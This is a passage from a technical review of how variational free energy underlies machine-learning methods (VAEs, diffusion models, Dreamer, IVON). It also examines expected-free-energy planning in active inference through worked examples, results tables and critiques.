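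Researchers also disagree about how much an analog circuit would help. Goemaere and colleagues expect it to settle almost instantly, whatever the depth, because the exponential fading comes from simulating the dynamics in discrete steps. Innocenti and colleagues write in the μPC paper that the problems they found are arguably independent of hardware. The chain of linear units supports them, because even in continuous time its slowest pattern of activity takes about 80 times as long to die away with 100 hidden units as with ten. Fast enough components could make that delay acceptable, but the circuit's designers would have to plan for settling times that grow with the square of the depth, or add something like Seely and Gould's running totals to each layer.

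## Variational methods that scaled without the principle

Predictive coding is designed to minimise free energy without backpropagation. Most machine-learning researchers instead used backpropagation on the same objective or a similar one. Their methods have scaled well since 2013, first for inferring hidden causes and more recently for inferring the weights of large networks.

### The variational autoencoder

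The wake-sleep algorithm of 1995 trained its generative and recognition networks on two different objectives. Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, showed how to train both networks on the free energy itself. Their variational autoencoder has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes an observation o and outputs the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a Gaussian q(s) over the hidden causes. The decoder takes a value of s and outputs a distribution p(o|s) over observations. With a standard Gaussian prior, the complexity term of the free energy has an exact formula:

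KL[q(s) ‖ p(s)] = ½ Σ_j (μ_j² + σ_j² − 1 − ln σ_j²)

The accuracy term has no such formula when the decoder is a neural network, so it must be estimated from samples of q. This makes the encoder hard to train, because backpropagation cannot differentiate through a random draw. An older estimator avoids the problem by multiplying the loss at each sample by the gradient of that sample's log probability, but Kingma and Welling found it too noisy to be practical. Their reparameterisation trick sets s = μ + σε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise, so gradients can pass through the sample to μ and σ.

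We can follow one training step on the one-unit model from the previous section, with prior N(0, 1), noise variance 1, decoder weight w = 1 and observation 2. The exact posterior has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.707.

1. Encode. Suppose the untrained encoder outputs μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.8. The complexity is 0.168 nats.
2. Sample. The noise is ε = −0.5, so s = 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.1.
3. Decode. The prediction is 0.1 and the error is 1.9. Leaving out constants, the negative accuracy is ½ × 1.9² = 1.805, and the estimate of F is 1.973.
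4. Differentiate. The gradient is −1.4 for μ, 0.5 for σ and −0.19 for w.
5. Update. With a learning rate of 0.1, μ rises to 0.64, σ falls to 0.75 and w rises to 1.019.

Both encoder outputs have moved towards the exact posterior. In a real network, step 4 continues backwards into the encoder's weights, so the update also changes the encoder's output for other observations. In this example, the older estimator of the accuracy gradient for μ has a standard deviation of 3.5, compared with 0.8 for the reparameterised one, so the older estimator would need about 19 times as many samples for the same precision.

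Kingma and Welling needed only one sample per observation when they trained on random batches of 100 observations. On handwritten digits and small images of faces, their method converged considerably faster than wake-sleep and reached a better bound in every experiment. Extra hidden causes did not lead to overfitting, and they attribute this to the complexity term. The objective was already twenty years old. The method scaled because the computation per step does not depend on the size of the data set, the encoder replaces a separate search for each observation, and ordinary backpropagation computes the gradients.

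### The diffusion loss as a weighted bound

Diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, belong to the same family. *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2021) describes the two halves of such a model as together forming a variational autoencoder. The encoder is fixed and adds Gaussian noise to an image o over many steps, producing increasingly noisy versions s₁, s₂, …, s_T. The decoder learns to reverse these steps.

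Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, derive the loss from the free energy of this model:

1. The free energy splits into one KL divergence per step, plus terms for the two ends of the chain. Each divergence compares the decoder's reverse step with the exact reverse step, which has a simple formula if the original image is known.
2. Both distributions are Gaussian. With fixed variances, the divergence reduces to a squared distance between their means, plus a constant.
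3. The noisy image at step t is s_t = √ᾱ_t o + √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε, where ᾱ_t measures how much of the original signal remains. Predicting the mean is therefore equivalent to predicting the noise ε.

Each term of the free energy becomes

w_t ‖ε − ε_θ(s_t, t)‖², where w_t = β_t² / (2σ_t² α_t (1 − ᾱ_t))

Here ε_θ is the network's prediction of the noise, β_t is the variance of the noise added at step t, α_t is 1 − β_t, and σ_t² is the variance of the decoder's step. The formula for s_t lets training compute s_t at a random t without simulating the earlier steps. The decoder then learns from one squared error at a time, although the full model has 1,000 steps.

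Ho and colleagues found that their images improved when they gave every step the same weight instead of w_t. With their noise schedule and σ_t² = β_t, the weight in the free energy is 0.27 at step 2 and 0.0055 at step 500, about 50 times less. The table compares the two losses on CIFAR-10. The Fréchet inception distance measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better.

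| Training loss | Code length, bits per colour value | Fréchet inception distance |
|---|---|---|
| Free energy | at most 3.70 | 13.51 |
| Equal weights | at most 3.75 | 3.17 |

Training on the free energy thus gave slightly better compression but much worse pictures. More than half of the code length of the model with the best pictures described details that people cannot see, and equal weights shift training towards the noisier images, where the network has to recover the visible structure. The original weights remain the natural choice for compression. *Variational Diffusion Models* (2021) used them and reached 2.65 bits per colour value on the same data, while the best variational autoencoder in its comparison reached 2.87.

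According to *Demystifying Variational Diffusion Models* (2024), most diffusion losses differ mainly in how they weight the noise levels. *Demystifying Diffusion Objectives* (2025) shows that typical reweighted losses equal a constant plus a sum of variational bounds, each at least as tight as the standard one. The argument supports weightings that change in only one direction as the noise level rises, and practitioners have been converging on these. Much of what engineers do now has a variational justification, but it came only after Ho and colleagues had chosen their loss by looking at the results.

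### The world model in Dreamer

Dreamer is a family of reinforcement-learning agents that learn a world model and then practise inside it. The world model is a variational autoencoder extended over time. A recurrent network summarises the past in a state h_t, and an encoder combines h_t with the current observation to give q(s_t). A dynamics predictor guesses s_t from h_t alone, which makes it the prior. The decoder reconstructs the observation and predicts the reward. *Dream to Generalize* (2025) writes the objective of the early versions as the ELBO of the observations and rewards, given the actions. Its negative is the free energy

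F = Σ_t ( KL[q(s_t) ‖ p(s_t|h_t)] − E_q[ln p(o_t, r_t|h_t, s_t)] )

where r_t is the reward.

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presents the third version, which changes the complexity term. It counts the divergence twice, once with weight 1 to train the dynamics predictor and once with weight 0.1 to train the encoder, and ignores both copies when the divergence is below 1 nat. Training therefore pushes the predictor to match the encoder much more strongly than it pushes the encoder to be predictable. If the encoder were pushed harder, the world model could make its hidden states trivial to predict by leaving out most of the information in the observations. The full complexity penalty had caused a similar failure thirty years earlier, when it removed nearly all the information from Hinton and van Camp's noisy weights.

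With these changes, one set of hyperparameters worked on more than 150 tasks. Across six model sizes, from 12 million to 400 million parameters, larger models scored higher and needed less experience. When Hafner and colleagues removed individual techniques, the treatment of the KL term mattered most, and performance depended more on reconstructing observations than on predicting rewards. A modified free energy is thus central to the agent's success, but a separate network chooses the actions. That network learns by reinforcement learning to maximise reward, with a small bonus for randomness.

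The design was still in use in late 2026. *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on Dreamer-style models with recurrent, transformer and state-space architectures. Other researchers have moved away from the bound on surprisal, using models that no longer assign probabilities to observations and so have no such bound to minimise. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes variants that predict the model's own internal representations instead of reconstructing observations. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) compares DreamerV3 with two newer variants, including R2-Dreamer, which aligns each hidden state with the encoder's representation of the current observation.

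### Why uncertainty over weights was harder

The models described so far have distributions over hidden causes but only one value for each weight. Putting a distribution over the weights too would show how much the data constrain them, but this proved much harder to scale. Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, write the objective as

λ E_q[average loss] + KL[q(θ) ‖ p(θ)]

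If the loss is a negative log likelihood and λ is the number of training examples, this is the free energy, with the weights θ as the hidden causes.

Even a mean-field Gaussian doubles the number of quantities to learn, because every weight needs a mean and a standard deviation. Sampling also adds noise to the gradients, and this noise disturbs every weight at once, whereas in a variational autoencoder it enters through the hidden causes of each observation. Researchers also blamed poorly chosen priors, and several theoretical papers questioned whether the approach could ever give both good accuracy and good uncertainty estimates.

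The usual method, Bayes by Backprop, treats the means and standard deviations as ordinary parameters and applies gradient descent to them. On CIFAR-10, Shen and colleagues measured 91.1 per cent accuracy for this method, compared with 91.9 for plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which learns no distribution. Its confidence estimates were also worse than SGD's. Shen and colleagues used this small data set partly because Bayes by Backprop is difficult to apply to larger ones.

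### The Bayesian learning rule

Khan and Rue (2021), in *The Bayesian Learning Rule*, replace ordinary gradients with natural gradients, which take into account how much a step changes the distribution. Moving a mean by 0.1 is a large change if the standard deviation is 0.01 and a negligible one if it is 10. For a single weight with a Gaussian q of mean m and precision h, the rule is

h ← (1 − ρ) h + ρ E_q[ℓ″(θ)]

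m ← m − (ρ/h) E_q[ℓ′(θ)]

where ρ is the learning rate and ℓ is the total loss, including a penalty that represents the prior. The precision follows a running average of the loss's curvature, and the mean takes smaller steps where the precision is high.

Suppose the loss is 2(θ − 3)², which has a curvature of 4 everywhere, and the mean starts at m = 0. With ρ = 1, the precision becomes 4 and the mean moves to 0 + 12/4 = 3, the minimum. The resulting variance of ¼ is that of the exact posterior. If we instead hold the variance at 1, the rule becomes gradient descent, and with ρ = 0.5 the mean alternates between 6 and 0 forever.

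Khan and Rue derive many known algorithms from one rule by changing the family of q and the approximations. A Gaussian with a full covariance matrix leads to Newton's method, while a diagonal covariance matrix leads to optimisers that adapt the step size for each weight. Deriving Adam also requires adding momentum, replacing curvature with squared gradients and taking a square root. The same rule yields the Kalman filter, expectation-maximisation and a version of dropout, which randomly switches off units during training.

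### IVON, an optimiser that resembles Adam

An earlier optimiser based on this rule had matched Adam's performance on ImageNet, but it needed the squared gradient of every training example separately, which roughly doubled the cost. *Handling the Positive-Definite Constraint in the Bayesian Learning Rule* (2020) made a cheaper estimate possible, and Shen and colleagues adapted it to large networks. Each step of their optimiser, called IVON, works as follows:

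1. Draw the weights from q, so that θ = m + σ × noise.
2. Compute the gradient g at θ by ordinary backpropagation.
3. Estimate the curvature as g(θ − m)/σ².
4. Update running averages of the gradient and the curvature.
5. Move m against the averaged gradient, divided by the averaged curvature, and recompute σ from the curvature.

Weight decay takes the place of the prior in step 5. The estimate in step 3 works because the gradient rises with the weight wherever the loss curves upwards. In the example above, with m = 0 and σ = 0.5, a draw of θ = 0.5 gives an estimate of −20, and θ = −0.5 gives 28. Their average is 4, the true curvature. Individual estimates are very noisy and can be negative, so IVON averages them over thousands of steps and adds a correction that keeps the precision positive.

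The table shows the main results. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal per token, and calibration error is the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy. Lower is better for both. AdamW is the standard variant of Adam. For the image tasks, IVON averages the predictions of 64 networks drawn from q.

| Network and data | Measure | AdamW | SGD | IVON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
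| GPT-2, 125 million weights | Perplexity | 18.1 | – | 17.9 |
| GPT-2, 355 million weights | Perplexity | 14.5 | – | 14.1 |
| GPT-2, 773 million weights | Perplexity | 13.0 | – | 12.6 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Accuracy | 75.2% | 76.6% | 77.5% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Calibration error | 0.066 | 0.038 | 0.022 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | Accuracy | 47.3% | 61.4% | 62.7% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | Calibration error | 0.421 | 0.138 | 0.019 |

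These results show that variational learning can work for large networks. The gains in accuracy are modest. For the largest GPT-2 model, the improvement is about 0.03 nats per token, and Shen and colleagues tuned IVON's settings on a smaller model while taking AdamW's from earlier work. On images, AdamW is a weak baseline, and IVON leads SGD by about one percentage point. The improvement in calibration is much larger. Training takes almost the same time as with AdamW, but averaging over 64 networks requires 64 forward passes for each prediction. A single pass with the mean weights gives 77.3 per cent accuracy on ImageNet and a calibration error of 0.035, which keeps most of the gain in accuracy but loses much of the gain in calibration. IVON also works poorly with batch normalisation, a common component of image networks.

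The evidence on fine-tuning is more mixed. On DeBERTaV3, a language model with 440 million weights, IVON beat AdamW on six of eight tasks, tied on one and lost on one. But the model's developers published AdamW scores that equal or exceed IVON's on all eight tasks, though Shen and colleagues could not reproduce those scores.

Later work has extended IVON to more kinds of fine-tuning. *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning* (2025) uses it for low-rank adaptation, which freezes a language model's weights and trains small added matrices. *Improving Audio Question Answering with Variational Inference* (2026) applies it to a model that answers questions about sound. *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (2026) uses the noise in the weights to explore during reinforcement learning, where an automatic checker scores the model's answers. A smaller λ increases the noise and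 makes the answers more varied. Here λ is set to control exploration and no longer has the value that Bayes' rule requires.

Pretraining has proved harder to speed up. *SVRG and Beyond via Posterior Correction* (2025) adds a correction to IVON that reduces the noise in its updates. On GPT-2 with 125 million weights, perplexity dropped sharply whenever the correction was switched on. But the correction requires extra gradients, and tripling the batch size worked about as well with the same amount of computation.

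### Next-token training as a limiting case

A language model learns to predict each token of a text from the tokens before it. Its probability for the whole text is the product of these predictions:

p(o) = Π_t p(o_t | o_1, …, o_{t−1})

The model has no hidden causes to infer, so there is no divergence from a posterior, and the free energy equals the surprisal, −ln p(o), which is the standard training loss. If a model gives the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1, the free energy is 0.693 + 1.386 + 2.303 = 4.382 nats. Minimising this over a large body of text is ordinary maximum likelihood. A Gaussian prior over the weights adds a penalty on large weights, but training still finds a single best value for each weight.

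If this argument treated a single value of the weights as a distribution q(θ) that has shrunk to a point, the free energy would be infinite. With a fixed continuous prior, once a weight's standard deviation is small, each further tenfold reduction adds about 2.3 nats to the complexity, without limit. Khan and Rue therefore call the use of a point distribution in this objective "fundamentally flawed". They keep a Gaussian of fixed width, whose entropy is constant, and approximate the average loss by the loss at the mean. Another option is to leave the weights out of q, as Kingma and Welling do in their main method.

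Ho and colleagues also arrive at next-token prediction, starting from a diffusion model. If the encoder hides one element of the data at each step instead of adding noise, the decoder has to restore the elements one at a time in a fixed order, predicting each from those already visible. The variational bound then becomes the loss of a model that makes these predictions.

Language models therefore minimise free energy in the sense that any model fitted by maximum likelihood does, including a straight line fitted by least squares with Gaussian noise. The description is correct, but it does not explain why a transformer trained on a large amount of text learns so much more than a straight line does.

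### Who deserves the credit

Proponents of the free energy principle can count all these methods as examples of free-energy minimisation. De Vries presents the case as a chain that leads from probability theory through Bayesian machine learning and variational inference to active inference. But he traces variational inference to statistical physics and the principle of maximum entropy, and its success therefore supports a step that active inference shares with the rest of machine learning. The step from variational inference to active inference needs separate evidence, and de Vries states that his paper contains no benchmark comparisons.

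The original papers point to other origins. Kingma and Welling cite no work by Friston and compare their method with wake-sleep. Ho and colleagues credit nonequilibrium thermodynamics, and say that "simplicity and empirical results" justify their design. Khan and Rue start from a variational form of Bayes' rule that the statistician Arnold Zellner published in 1988, and Shen and colleagues build on Khan and Rue's rule without discussing the free energy principle. The DreamerV3 paper has 66 references, none of them to Friston's work. Dreamer still has a connection to Friston, because its lead developer, Danijar Hafner, wrote a paper with him and others in 2020 about perception and action as the minimisation of a divergence. But the first Dreamer paper appeared in 2019, and it belongs to a line of work on latent world models that goes back further.

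Critics can add that a description given after the fact predicts nothing. If engineers had followed the free energy literally, they would have kept the original weights in the diffusion loss, which produced worse pictures, and given Dreamer's encoder the full complexity penalty. A defender could reply that free energy measures the quality of probabilistic predictions, not how pictures look, and that the original diffusion weights did better by that measure. This is a fair answer, but the engineer still has to choose what to optimise.

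IVON offers better support for taking the objective seriously, because restoring the distribution over weights that standard training leaves out makes the same networks slightly more accurate and much better calibrated. This is evidence for Bayesian learning, whether or not the physical argument about Markov blankets is sound. Khan and Rue show that their rule yields many successful algorithms, but they do not claim that this derivation explains why the algorithms work well. The rule gained support when it led to IVON, a new optimiser that Shen and colleagues could test against AdamW.

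## Planning by expected free energy

Dreamer uses a free energy to fit its world model but not to choose its actions. Active inference, the account of perception, learning and action built on the free energy principle, uses a free energy for both. VFE cannot score a plan directly because it is computed from an observation, and a plan's observations are still in the future. Since 2015, Friston and his colleagues have therefore scored plans by a related quantity, the expected free energy (EFE). Unlike the ELBO, EFE comes from the free-energy literature, so any advantage it brings could fairly be credited to the principle.

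### One definition, two forms

Let π be a plan, a sequence of future actions. The agent's world model predicts the hidden states and observations that would follow, with probabilities q(s|π) and q(o|π). The agent also has a deliberately biased model p̃(o, s), which gives high probability to the outcomes it wants. The EFE of the plan is

G(π) = E_q[ln q(s|π) − ln p̃(o, s)]

where the average runs over future states and future observations. Lower is better.

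Suppose first that the preferences concern observations. The biased model is then p̃(o) p̃(s|o), and p̃(o) is the preference prior. Let q(s|o, π) be the belief that the agent would hold after seeing o. Adding and subtracting its logarithm gives

G(π) = −E_q[ln p̃(o)] − E_q[KL[q(s|o, π) ‖ q(s|π)]] + E_q[KL[q(s|o, π) ‖ p̃(s|o)]]

The first term is the expected negative log-preference, which is low when the plan leads to preferred outcomes. The second subtracts the expected information gain, the average distance between the agent's beliefs before and after the observation. The last is the mismatch between the belief the agent would reach and the posterior of the biased model. The usual formula assumes that these two distributions are equal and drops the mismatch, leaving preference plus information gain. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (2024) describes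 this intuitive sum as one of EFE's main attractions.

If the preferences concern hidden states instead, the biased model is p(o|s) p̃(s), with the ordinary likelihood, and the definition splits differently:

G(π) = KL[q(s|π) ‖ p̃(s)] + E_q[H[p(o|s)]]

The first term, risk, measures how far the predicted states are from the preferred ones. The second, ambiguity, is the average entropy of the observations once the state is known, so it penalises states that produce noisy observations. This form needs no assumption about the posterior.

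Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, treat the two forms as mathematically equivalent, which holds for a single biased model with no mismatch. In general, the risk-plus-ambiguity score exceeds the other by exactly the mismatch term, so moving the preferences from observations to states may produce a different agent. Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, address the problem of deriving the various formulations from one root definition.

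### A choice between two arms and a cue

A reward lies behind one of two arms, left or right, with equal odds. The agent has two steps. It can enter an arm, which it cannot leave again, or it can first look at a cue that reveals the side. The log-preferences are +2 for finding the reward, −2 for finding nothing and 0 for seeing the cue. (Normalising the preferences adds the same constant to every plan of two steps, so it does not affect the choice.)

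Looking at the cue has a log-preference of 0 and tells the agent which of two equally likely sides is correct, an information gain of ln 2 = 0.69 nats. The agent then enters the correct arm, which has a log-preference of 2, and learns nothing new. If the agent instead enters an arm immediately, the expected log-preference is ½ × 2 + ½ × (−2) = 0. Entering the arm also reveals the correct side, but too late for the agent to use that information.

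| Plan | Expected log-preference | Information gain | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue, then the arm it indicates | 2 | 0.69 | −2.69 |
| An arm at once, then stay | 0 | 0.69 | −0.69 |
| Cue, then the left arm regardless | 0 | 0.69 | −0.69 |

The agent should look at the cue. The last row shows that this result depends on letting the second action respond to the first observation. A planner that compares only fixed sequences of actions scores every sequence at −0.69, so it does not favor looking at the cue.

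Each piece of information also counts only once in the table. An agent that stays in its arm sees the same outcome twice but learns from it only the first time. A planner that does not update its beliefs between steps would count the 0.69 nats again and score the plan at −1.39. With correct updating, the total does not depend on how the evidence is divided between steps. If the cue were wrong one time in five, it would provide 0.19 nats, and entering the arm would provide the remaining 0.50. Not every measure of learning has this property. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) compares four rules that reward changes in belief and finds that two of them can give more reward for a series of small updates than for complete information at once, even when the series reveals strictly less. Expected information gain is higher for the complete information.

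### When the information term matters

An agent that maximises reward also goes to the cue first if it plans over beliefs. If the log-preferences are its rewards, going to the cue first is worth 0 + 2 = 2 and entering an arm at once is worth 0. Decision theorists call this difference the value of information. The agent needs no separate term for it, because the expected reward from the second step already includes it. The cue example, a standard illustration of active inference, therefore doesn't show that EFE has an advantage over reward.

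The information term changes the decision when the agent has to give up reward to learn something. Suppose that looking at the cue has a log-preference of −1, and that the agent can instead leave by an exit worth 1.5, which reveals nothing. The reward maximiser compares 2 − 1 = 1 with 1.5 and leaves. The EFE agent compares expected free energies of −1.69 for the cue and −1.5 for the exit, and looks at the cue because its value is lower. It gives up 0.5 units of reward to gain 0.69 nats of information.

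Whether this is sensible depends on what the agent can do with the information later. If it will face the same maze many times, a planner that looks only two steps ahead undervalues the knowledge, and the information term partly corrects the error. If the knowledge has no later use, the agent has lost reward for nothing. EFE assigns the same value, in nats, to learning which of two irrelevant coins is under a cup as to learning where the reward is. Kandemir and Çelikok (2026) prove in *What Information Buys in Active Inference* that these losses can be large. In one of their constructions, an agent curious about how hidden states produce observations keeps choosing a worse action because it produces many different observations. If the environment is large enough to keep supplying new ones, the agent's losses grow in proportion to the number of episodes.

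### The objection that exploration was added by hand

Proponents usually justify EFE by a consistency argument. Agents minimise free energy, so an agent that predicts its own behaviour must expect to choose plans that minimise free energy in the future. Millidge and colleagues reply that this argument requires a definition of the free energy of a future observation, and that EFE is not the natural one. VFE compares the generative model with the belief held after the observation. Carrying this over to the future gives a quantity they call the free energy of the future:

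FEF(π) = E_q[ln q(s|o, π) − ln p̃(o, s)]

The expected free energy (EFE, or G) uses q(s|π), the belief before the observation, where the free energy of the future (FEF) uses q(s|o, π), the belief after it. The two differ by the expected information gain, so G = FEF − information gain. Millidge and colleagues conclude that the exploration term is "present by construction" and does not follow from variational inference.

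In the cue example, the free energy of the future is −2 for looking first and 0 for entering an arm at once. These are the reward maximiser's values with the sign reversed. Millidge and colleagues argue that this objective discourages exploration, because it can be written as an accuracy term plus the information gain, which the agent would then try to keep small. Their interpretation treats the biased likelihood p̃(o|s) as the agent's fixed preferences. If p̃(o) is fixed instead, as in the example, a change in the accuracy term cancels the penalty, so the objective neither rewards nor penalises information gain. Under either assumption, the agent has no reason to explore for its own sake.

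The free energy of the future is an upper bound on the expected surprisal of future observations under the preference prior, just as VFE is an upper bound on surprisal. Another part of the objection is that EFE lies below this expected surprisal when inference is accurate, so an agent can lower its EFE without making preferred outcomes any more likely.

Millidge and colleagues propose replacing EFE with the divergence between an agent's predicted and preferred futures, KL[q(o, s|π) ‖ p̃(o, s)]. This divergence contains the same information gain and reduces to VFE once the observation is known, so one objective could serve for both perception and planning. It equals EFE minus ambiguity, so the agent no longer avoids places where observations are noisy. The proposal explains more clearly where exploration comes from, but they still had to choose this divergence over others.

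A different justification starts from the physics of self-organisation. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* describes how EFE arises if the steady-state density replaces the generative model. EFE is then an upper bound on surprisal while a system approaches its steady state, and equals surprisal once the system reaches it. This justification depends on the contested physical argument, and someone would still have to specify the steady state for an artificial agent.

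### Recovering EFE from variational free energy

De Vries, Nuijten and colleagues answer the objection by keeping VFE as the only objective and changing the model. They first stated the result in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning* (2025), and Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, give a fuller version with experiments. Besides the preference prior p̃(s), the model receives two "epistemic priors":

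e(π) ∝ exp(H[q(s|π)]) and e(s) ∝ exp(−H[q(o|s)])

The prior over plans favours those that keep many future states possible, and the prior over states favours those in which observations are clear.

1. Write the VFE of the enlarged model, in which every prior contributes its negative logarithm: F[q] = E_q[ln q(o, s, π) − ln p(o, s, π) − ln p̃(s) − ln e(π) − ln e(s)].
2. Substitute the epistemic priors. On average, −ln e(π) becomes ln q(s|π), which combines with −ln p̃(s) to form the risk. The term −ln e(s) becomes the ambiguity.
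3. Collect the terms. Up to a constant, F[q] = E_q[G(π)] + KL[q(o, s, π) ‖ p(o, s, π)].

Minimising this F gives each plan π a probability proportional to p(π) exp(−G(π) − C(π)), where p(π) represents habits and C(π) penalises predictions that depart from the world model. A further prior, e(o, s) ∝ exp(KL[q(θ|o, s) ‖ q(θ|s)]), adds a reward, called novelty in this literature, for information about the model's parameters θ. The algebra is correct, and it shows that planning by EFE can use the methods of variational inference. De Vries concludes that EFE "does not introduce a new principle".

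The epistemic priors appear to be chosen rather than derived. The theorem begins with the condition that they "are chosen as" given, and they depend on q, the result of the inference, whereas an ordinary prior is fixed before inference starts. And because each prior enters F through its logarithm, the same method can produce many other objectives. Reversing the sign in the exponent of e(s), for example, yields an agent that seeks out unclear observations and also minimises VFE. So the result answers the objection that EFE is incompatible with VFE, but the designer still has to add the exploration term, now as a prior.

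Later papers from the same group support this reading. In *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026) rewrite the priors as entropy terms added to an ordinary VFE, and say that the choice of these terms is the only commitment specific to active inference. They also prove that the epistemic priors are not enough for proper planning. Because VFE rewards random actions, the objective also needs the correction +H[q(a_t|s_{t−1})] at every step t, where a_t is the action. Miguel Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues had derived this correction in 2024 for planners with no drive to explore. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) extends the scheme to agents that also learn how their actions change the world, which requires adding an epistemic prior for each additional factor of the model.

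De Vries argues that the priors might come from the principle after all. When many small agents combine into a larger one, their random fluctuations average out, and the larger agent responds almost deterministically to what it senses. Its remaining uncertainty is about the environment, and EFE is then supposed to follow without added priors. But de Vries says only that the epistemic priors achieve "a similar effect", so the argument does not derive them. It also would not apply to a program that is not built from smaller agents.

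### What the priors do in small mazes

Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries tested their priors in three environments. The first is a maze like the one in the example, except that the agent learns the side only at the cue. In the second, the Reactivity Maze, moves can fail at random, so the agent has to react to where it ends up. It can also choose a smaller, safe reward. The third, DoorKey, is a standard grid world in which the agent sees only the nine squares around it and must find a key, open a door and reach a goal. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the agent reached the main goal.

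| Planner | Cue maze | Reactivity Maze | DoorKey |
|---|---|---|---|
| VFE with epistemic priors | 100 | 100 | 89 |
| VFE with the planning correction only | 52 | 17 | 89 |
| VFE with preferences only | 48 | 0 | 4 |
| EFE by tree search over beliefs | 100 | 94 | – |
| EFE of fixed plans | 100 | 61 | – |

The two versions without epistemic priors never visit the cue, so they succeed about half the time in the first maze. This shows that the priors make the agent seek information, but neither baseline is a competent reward maximiser. Both choose each action from the agent's location alone, so they cannot represent the plan of going wherever the cue points. A planner that chose actions based on the agent's beliefs could represent this plan, and would visit the cue to get the reward. The information term therefore makes up for a limitation of the planner here. Fixed plans do well in the first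 maze because only the cue provides information. In the Reactivity Maze, where the cue is useful only if the agent reacts to it, the same method visits the cue in only 66 per cent of episodes. The epistemic priors make no difference on DoorKey, since an agent that moves towards its goal finds the key and the door along the way.

Later experiments by Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues show larger gains. In a version of Frozen Lake where the agent can use a step to switch to sharper sensors, full EFE planning succeeds in 95.9 per cent of episodes, compared with 54.5 per cent for the planner that has only the planning correction. In Wumpus World, where the agent must locate hidden dangers from faint signals, the figures are 40.7 and 5.5 per cent. In RockSample, a rover can check the quality of three rocks from a distance before collecting any. The EFE planner averages a reward of 4.01, while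 every other planner goes straight to the exit for a reward of 1.

As in the cue maze, those planners are handicapped because their actions depend on the state and not on what the agent has learned about the rocks. RockSample comes from a 2004 paper by Trey Smith and Reid Simmons on planning over beliefs to maximise reward, but the comparison includes no planner of that kind. The EFE planner makes its own simplification by holding its belief about the parameters fixed while it plans, so the information gains at different steps add up. A plan that checks the same rock twice therefore gets full credit both times, the double counting that the cue example avoided.

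### The cost of looking ahead

The number of plans grows exponentially with the horizon. With four actions, there are 256 four-step plans and about 10^12 20-step plans. Early active-inference agents scored every plan on a list, which is practical only for short horizons.

Sophisticated inference, which Friston and colleagues published in 2021, searches a tree of future beliefs instead. At each step the tree branches on the agent's possible actions and then on the observations that could follow, and the agent updates its belief along each branch. This yields the correct score of −2.69 in the cue example, because the second action can differ between branches. But with four actions and two possible observations, the tree has eight branches per step and about 10^18 paths after 20 steps. Later versions skip unpromising branches, so they can plan further ahead, but the number of paths still grows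 exponentially.

#### Message passing

Message passing avoids listing plans. The factor graph of a planning problem is a chain, with one section per time step that connects the previous state, the action, the next state and the observation. Each node multiplies its incoming messages by its factor, sums out every variable except the one it shares with the receiver, and sends the result. Messages running forwards carry predictions from the present, and messages running backwards carry preferences from the future. With five locations and four actions, each section's transition factor has 5 × 5 × 4 = 100 entries, so a sweep over 20 steps handles 2,000 entries instead of 10^12 plans. The amount of computation grows linearly with the horizon.

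For EFE, the messages also have to include the entropy terms, which depend on the beliefs that the messages are meant to compute. Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues handle this circularity by giving each entropy term its own auxiliary distribution and alternating between updating these and the messages until both stop changing, typically within 150 rounds. Some entropy terms have positive signs and others negative, so the algorithm minimises over some auxiliary distributions and maximises over others. The usual convergence guarantees for message passing do not apply here. The algorithm needs damping, which slows each update, and the user has to set the amount of damping separately for each environment.

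In the reactive version that De Vries recommends for robots, nodes respond to changes instead of following a fixed schedule. A new reading from one sensor alters one likelihood factor, and the change spreads only as far as it affects neighbouring beliefs. Nodes can also suppress messages that are nearly uniform, since these carry almost no information. De Vries's group has built this into RxInfer, an open-source toolbox for the Julia programming language. The user specifies a model and constraints on q, and the software derives the messages.

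De Vries argues that inference can be stopped at any deadline, assuming that each local update reduces the free energy. The argument is sound for perception with well-behaved approximations, but weaker for planning by expected free energy (EFE), because when an algorithm minimises over some variables and maximises over others, later rounds do not always improve on earlier ones. The published EFE planner sweeps through the time steps in a fixed order, so its results do not test reactive scheduling.

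#### A Bellman equation over beliefs

Reinforcement learning handles long horizons with dynamic programming. It computes the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow, so it never has to list whole plans. *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models* (Nuijten and de Vries, 2026) explains that this does not work directly for EFE, because the information gain depends on the agent's current beliefs as well as its state. The remedy is to include those beliefs in the state. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) places EFE in an existing class of decision problems whose rewards depend on beliefs. *On efficient computation in active inference* (2023) had already used dynamic programming to compute EFE recursively.

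Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, turn sophisticated inference into a Bellman equation:

G(x, b) = min_a { risk + ambiguity + γ E[G(x′, b′)] }

Here x is the part of the state the agent can observe, b is its belief about the rest, and γ is a discount factor below 1. The amount of computation grows linearly with planning depth. The solution gives an action for every combination of x and b, so the agent does not need to plan again while it acts.

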